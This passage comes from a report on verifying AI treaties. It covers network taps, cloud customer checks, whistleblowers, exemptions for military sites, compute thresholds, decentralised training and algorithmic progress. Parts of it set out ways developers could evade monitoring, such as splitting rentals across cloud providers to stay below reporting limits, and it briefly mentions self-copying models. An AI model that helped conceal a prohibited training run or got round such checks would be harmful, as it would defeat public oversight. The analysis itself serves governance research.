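The second layer consists of *network taps*, devices that copy the data moving along a cable. In Cankaya's design, the tap sends inspectors only a *hash*, a short code calculated from the data that does not reveal its contents. The company keeps the data, and inspectors can later ask for a random piece of it, which goes into a sealed room at the data centre. Computers there confirm that the piece matches the hash, run the job again and report whether the job complied with the rules.

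Taps are easier to use on chips that serve customers than on chips that train models. Inspectors can draw a boundary around a few hundred customer-serving chips and check that all outgoing data responds to an incoming request. Secret training on those chips would probably produce traffic that matched no request. In a training cluster, the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster, or else the taps would have to handle the enormous flow of data between chips. A company that understates the size of a declared training run may therefore be harder to catch than one that trains on chips meant for customers.

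The third layer is sensors that measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. They can be added to existing data centres, but nobody has a reliable way to convert their readings into a number of operations. Baker and colleagues think that both taps and sensors are best suited to the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms and larger stocks of chips make failing to detect a small share of computing more dangerous.

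| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | The code and data each chip used | Early versions are on sale, but a skilled attacker could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data entering or leaving a group of chips | Many parts are on sale, but the complete system still needs building and testing |
| Sensors | Whether power use and other physical signs fit the declared jobs | Simple meters exist, but the methods for interpreting them do not |

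Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents his design as a working draft for others to criticise. His targets are installation within weeks or months and a cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware. The field is still small. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss this kind of evidence. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes an earlier meeting of about 40 people, which he calls the first of its kind on verifying AI treaties.

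Much of the difficulty arises because Baker and colleagues, like Cankaya, design for the worst case, in which a government conspires with its chipmakers, cloud companies and developers. Cankaya advises researchers to put little effort into chips that two rival countries could both trust, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent thirty years trying to build trusted electronics and succeeded only with very simple devices.

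A company deceiving its own government usually has no such help. Its chips come from a manufacturer that has no part in the scheme, and it may rent them from a cloud company that doesn't know about it either. A national regulator could then get useful figures from the performance counters already built into the chips, provided it checked for tampering. So although the technology is not ready for an agreement between rivals, a government could start monitoring its own companies with much less advanced tools.

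### What a cloud company knows about its tenants

A tenant does not control the building, so the cloud company can observe and report some of what the tenant does. It knows who pays the bill, how many chips the tenant uses and for how long. It can also measure how much data the chips exchange with the outside world and see which internet addresses they contact. It normally can't see the model or the training data, and customers would object if it could.

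These measurements can give a rough idea of what a tenant is doing. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which an AI system used records of power, memory use and temperature to infer whether chips were training or running a model, and how large the model was. Such inferences could help a cloud company decide which customers to question, but they are weak evidence for accusing anyone.

*Know-your-customer* rules, which banks already follow, would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. For large jobs, the companies might also have to find out who owns the customer and what the computing is for. On the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 6.9 million chip-hours on H100s, or about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Few customers spend that much in a month, so checks on large orders would not burden ordinary users.

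The main weakness is that a tenant can divide the work among several cloud companies, as in the earlier example of a developer renting from four. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. If cloud companies had to report any customer who used more than 2 million chip-hours in a month, a tenant who needed 6.9 million could rent about 1.7 million from each of four companies without triggering a report.

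The companies would have to pool their figures for anyone to see the total. They would also need to record customers in the same way and trace who owns them, since a developer could rent through four subsidiaries. Competing firms will not want to show one another their customer lists, so a regulator would be better placed to combine the reports. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the flow of data between sites could reveal a training run split between them, but newer training methods exchange data much less often, which makes any pattern harder to detect. In 2025 they judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the problem.

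Trager and colleagues propose that all data centres report customers who train frontier models, but no major jurisdiction appears to require this. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Donald Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement a year later, before the department had finished the rule. The US policies of January and November 2026 on remote access to chips are aimed at Chinese users and do not cover an American start-up that rents from an American cloud company. The EU's AI Act requires the developer, not the owner of the chips, to report large training runs.

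### Employees who might talk

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews can reveal a secret training run without new technology. Baker and colleagues treat them as two further layers of verification and consider them among the quickest to introduce.

A whistleblower programme may miss undeclared training because employees don't know what their company declared. An engineer may know that her team trained a model in March, for example, but not that the company left it out of its declaration. Inspectors could therefore show employees the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and ask whether those parts are accurate. They could hold these interviews in a private office near the company and make them all the same length, so that nobody could tell who had talked.

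Interviews can also catch people who are hiding something. If inspectors separately ask ten engineers how many chips a project used, the engineers will struggle to give the same false answer. To protect trade secrets, the company and the inspectors would agree on the range of questions in advance. Baker and colleagues point out that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

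Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain the data centres. The table shows the chance that at least one person speaks up, assuming everyone who knows about the project is equally likely to do so and decides independently.

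| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 1,254 | Over 99.9% | 71% |

Real people do not decide independently. A company would choose loyal staff for a secret project and tell most of them only what they needed to know, so the true chances are probably lower. The table still shows that a project of several hundred people can be risky to hide even if nearly all of them are loyal, while a team of five may well keep its secret.

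Rewards for whistleblowers would help if the fines are large enough to pay for them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information leads to, and paid out about $600 million in 2023. The same share of California's maximum fine for an AI violation would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is not much for a well-paid engineer who may never work in the industry again. The reward from an EU fine of $1.5 billion, as in the earlier example, would be at least $150 million.

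AI could weaken this layer by taking over more of the engineering, which would let a company train a large model with fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI systems that do this engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company that trained its own systems could remove this behaviour, although the people who removed it would then be witnesses.

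How easily inspectors could detect training on the same 2,000 chips would depend on who was using them. If the management of a company with thousands of employees orders the training, researchers, cluster managers and executives will know about it, and inspectors already have a list of people to interview. If a few employees do it without permission, they use computing worth about $35 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. That use should appear in the company's own records, and its managers have a strong reason to investigate.

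A five-person start-up that rents the chips has no such managers, and inspectors may never have heard of it. The cloud company is probably the only outsider that knows how much computing the start-up is using. Customer checks therefore matter more for small tenants than any whistleblower programme.

### Military and classified sites

An agreement could treat military and classified sites, including those run by contractors, in at least three ways.

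Exempting all military work, as the EU's AI Act does, would be simplest, but it would leave a much larger gap in monitoring than any accounting error. A single exempt site with 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in six days. The exemption would also give companies a reason to seek defence contracts.

Alternatively, governments could declare how many chips each classified site holds but keep their use secret. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so a government might accept this even for sensitive sites. Other countries could then calculate the most training each site could do, though they couldn't tell whether it was doing any. The parties could also limit the total number of exempt chips, and inspectors could count chips as they entered or left.

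Inspectors could instead check the work itself without learning its details. For warhead inspections, researchers have developed *information barriers*, devices that examine the radiation from a warhead and show only whether it passes. Cankaya's sealed room follows the same principle, but its computers would have to run complicated software on secret models, whereas a warhead test checks one narrow thing. A ministry would worry that even a few leaked bits might matter, and it would certainly want its own staff to accompany the inspectors, as is normal in arms control.

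Reports from contractors' employees are unlikely to make up for weak technical checks. Ministries vet these employees, divide the work so that few people know the whole project, and can prosecute anyone who discusses it. A whistleblower programme would work only if the government gave employees permission to speak to inspectors.

At first, rival governments seem unlikely to accept more than a count of the chips at classified sites and monitoring everywhere else. The exemption from monitoring should apply to particular chips at particular sites, never to a whole company. Otherwise a developer with one defence contract could label its commercial training as military work. A national regulator with security clearance could check for mislabelling, but only if the defence ministry let them in.

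## How much computing a prohibited model needs, and whether it can be scattered

The number of private groups a monitor has to worry about depends on the training threshold. If reaching it takes a billion dollars' worth of hardware, only large companies matter, and inspectors already know who they are. If it takes a few million dollars' worth, start-ups, universities, rich individuals and some criminal groups matter too.

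### What it costs to reach a threshold

The table gives the cost of reaching three thresholds in 90 days. It uses the earlier assumptions that H100s run at 40% of their peak speed and cost $35,000 each to buy or $2 an hour to rent.

| Training threshold | H100s needed | Cost to buy | Cost to rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban proposed by Scher and colleagues) | 320 | $11 million | $1.4 million |
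| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | 3,200 | $110 million | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California and New York) | 32,000 | $1.1 billion | $140 million |

Staff, data and failed experiments would add to these figures. For comparison, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Renting enough H100s to match GPT-5's training compute would cost about $92 million.

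A small non-profit project has already started a training run above the lowest threshold. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the Marin project is training a model with 535 billion weights (also called parameters) on 18 trillion tokens. A foundation named after Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the computing. The model uses only 23 billion of its weights for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb the training takes:

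6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That much computing is two and a half times the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, and would cost about $3.5 million to rent. Marin has ten full-time staff (Hall 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). It publishes its progress live, so any monitor would notice it, but a secret team of that size would have few potential whistleblowers.

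### Training one model at many sites

A group that wanted to avoid owning one large cluster might try decentralised training. In an ordinary data centre, chips exchange results after every training step, over connections thousands of times faster than a household's. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with the same step-by-step exchange would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed.

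Decentralised projects therefore exchange results much less often:

1. Each site gets a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for many steps.
2. The site works out how its weights have changed and sends a compressed version of the changes.
3. The project averages the changes from all the sites and updates the shared model.
4. The sites start again from the updated model.

With DiLoCo, a training method introduced in 2023, sites can work for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites, because the copies of the model drift apart and averaging them achieves less than the same work done together. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing. If every further eightfold increase lost another third of what remained, a project with 10,000 sites would need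 about six times as much computing as a single data centre. This is a simple extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model on so many sites.

Later stages of training are easier to scatter. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. Separate machines can produce those attempts while communicating little. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for its INTELLECT-2 model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the scattered training may not have been the cause.

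Large companies also train across several sites, but they do so to get enough power and space. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes how Google and others are linking data centres over specialised networks because single sites run short of both. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI considers a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites feasible, but expects companies to build bigger single sites first. Inspectors of such a run would face the accounting problem Daley describes, not a search for hidden sites.

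### What open projects have trained

Several groups have trained models over the internet and published the results. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of the first three models below, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth. The same rule of thumb gives their training compute.

| Model | Year | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Fraction of GPT-5's estimated compute |
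|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 1/1,100 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1/230 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/140 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/2,600 |

The gap is wider for the largest models. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as xAI's Grok 4. But all four runs in the table passed 10²² FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require approval. Covenant-72B used almost half the computing at which the treaty's ban would apply.

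Covenant-72B is about as capable as a good open model from 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67%, against 66% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Consilience scored 24%, no better than guessing, although it used 60% as much training compute as Covenant-72B. So a group that manages to scatter a large training run may still end up with a poor model.

Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, equal to about 18 H100s, so all of them would have had to register under the 16-chip cluster threshold. Pluralis-8B relied mostly on consumer hardware, with contributors supplying 330 machines over 40 days. It got 63% as much training from its computing power as an H100 data centre would have.

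The Pluralis project also divided the model so that no contributor ever had all the weights, which could make it hard to decide who has to declare such a run. But its organisers controlled who could join and monitored the machines, so a regulator would have known whom to ask. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no project had yet operated without any central control, although some were trying to.

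In a press release, a rival company, 0G Labs (2026), claims to have trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, before Covenant-72B. The number of weights alone does not establish how much computing the training took.

These projects were all public, so they don't show that anyone could train a model this way in secret. A project that recruits strangers has to advertise, and an inspector could join it. If a group doesn't recruit, it has to buy or rent every chip itself, which leaves sales and cloud records that inspectors can check.

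### Whether scattered training could catch up

According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralised training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the largest ordinary runs have grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised projects would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because decentralised projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

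The newest runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 did in 2024, or roughly fivefold growth a year, which is no faster than at the frontier. Two projects are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't suggest that decentralized training is catching up.

Epoch AI bases its upper limits on other shared computing projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A training project of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, as much as GPT-4 needed. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulations are very different from AI training, so the Folding@home figure is only a rough guide. A secret group also could not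 appeal for volunteers as Folding@home did.

A developer trying to avoid monitoring might accept costs that others would not. In a modelling study, Rahman finds that clusters individually below proposed registration limits could together exceed some proposed training thresholds, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. The exact figures are uncertain because the model extrapolates from much smaller experiments and assumes plenty of good training data. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the 16-chip proposal, so this criticism comes from a supporter of strict limits.

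### How long a fixed threshold keeps its meaning

The treaty draft assumed that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, but Barnett cites estimates of this *algorithmic progress* that range from 3 to 60. The time before a model can be trained within a fixed limit is:

years = log(compute needed now ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Training GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 66 times the proposed ban's threshold. At the low rate, the compute needed to train an equally good model falls threefold each year, so developers could train one below the threshold after log 66 ÷ log 3 ≈ 3.8 years. The table gives the time from GPT-5's release in August 2025.

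| Limit on training an equal of GPT-5 | Threefold progress a year | Sixtyfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 months | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 years | 1 year |
| 16 H100s running for a year | 5.3 years | 17 months |
| One H100 running for a year | 7.8 years | 2.1 years |

If the high estimate is right, developers have been able to match GPT-5 without breaking the proposed ban since about August 2026, but if the low estimate is right, they will not be able to until 2029. Governments therefore have very little basis for estimating how long a treaty would remain useful.

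Small groups do not automatically benefit from the fastest progress. Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B with a little over half the computing, more than two and a half years later, though scattering the training probably made it less efficient. Marin has improved faster. Hall reports that a new design should have made its training 6.7 times as efficient as the team's earlier method, and in practice made it 3.6 times as fast on an older type of Google chip. Part of this gain was catching up, since leading developers already used the same general kind of design. Marin publishes its methods, so other small teams can use them too.

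Cheaper chips widen the group of possible developers further. Rahman uses an estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing as it did the year before. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, that would cut the cost of matching GPT-5 from $92 million to under $1 million in a little over three years, or in about one year if annual progress were sixtyfold.

A training threshold also does not cover *inference scaling*, which means getting better answers from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer. Barnett points out that governments might have to monitor this use too if it made models dangerous. But very heavy use may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

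### Raising or lowering the threshold

Regulators could revise a threshold as technology changes, but they would first have to decide what it is for. They would have to raise it as the biggest training runs grow if they wanted to keep covering only the leading developers, but lower it if they wanted to keep a particular capability out of private hands.

The EU faces pressure to raise its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari notes that the AI Act lets the European Commission update this figure but sets no formula for doing so. One group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. The higher threshold would reduce the burden on smaller developers, but by Epoch AI's estimate it would have excluded GPT-5.

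A treaty intended to prevent dangerous models would instead have to lower its threshold over time. If progress is threefold a year, the threshold would have to drop from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²³ after two years. If progress is sixtyfold a year, it would have to drop to 10²² in under 14 months. A single H100 can do that much training in about 290 days, so the ban would then apply to people who own one chip.

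An automatic formula would be faster than negotiating each change, but governments would have to agree on a rate of progress. If they chose threefold a year and the true rate was sixtyfold, the threshold would be 20 times too high after the first year and 400 times too high after the second.

### Four possible responses, and what they cost

One response is to limit the memory in unregistered clusters as well as their speed. During training, a site has to hold the model, or its part of the model, in the chips' memory, so a memory limit makes it harder to train large models on small clusters. Barnett thinks this might be enough to deal with scattered training, and Rahman also recommends it. Barnett notes that only a few suppliers make the advanced memory that AI chips use, so a regulator could count it at those suppliers. The drawback is that laboratories that need a lot of memory for harmless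 work, such as running large open models, would have to register. The limit would also be less effective against projects that divide a model among sites, as Pluralis did.

Governments could instead lower the cluster threshold, but they would then have to monitor more small owners. This would work only temporarily, because at the highest rate of progress the threshold would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about eight months.

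Tracking chips is a more direct way to detect scattered training. Scattering wastes computing, so it takes more chips than ordinary training and leaves a group with more purchases to explain. Rahman considers tracking one of the most effective measures, along with whistleblower programmes and ordinary detective work, but expects little from monitoring internet traffic. Barnett would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from cloud companies. That would keep chips in places inspectors can visit, but universities and small firms would depend even more on a few large companies and could lose access if those companies raised prices or refused them service.

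The last response is to restrict research that makes training more efficient or easier to scatter. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. But the same research also helps large companies reuse old hardware and keep a training run going when machines fail. Kryś and colleagues add that it could let people train models on private data without handing the data over, and could stop a few companies from controlling AI. Restrictions would also come too late for methods that researchers have already published, and would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

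### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and uses his own judgement to rate how easily they could undo each one.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; governments fail to deter or punish violations |
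| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production; scattered training becomes practical; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics changes |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms improve; new methods need far less computing; a developer trains or releases a dangerous model; someone releases a model that can run and copy itself without human help |

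Governments can reverse most of the developments in the first row by changing their policies. Those in the last row mostly involve information, which people can copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett argues that even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to other countries that no copy remained.

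Chips fall between these extremes. A government can seize a hidden cluster if it finds one, and old chips eventually wear out, but Barnett warns that the spread of chips to very large numbers of owners might be irreversible in practice. Governments therefore have good reason to start a chip register before they agree on a threshold, since they can change the threshold later but may not be able to find chips that nobody recorded at sale.

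Barnett also argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That argument could justify restrictions at almost any time, so the burden of the first steps matters. He considers it fairly small and says his proposals would not halt AI development. Reporting and chip registers would add little work for large companies, which already keep most of the records. Limits on sales would be harder on small buyers, who would give up owning their chips long before anyone knew whether a treaty was coming.
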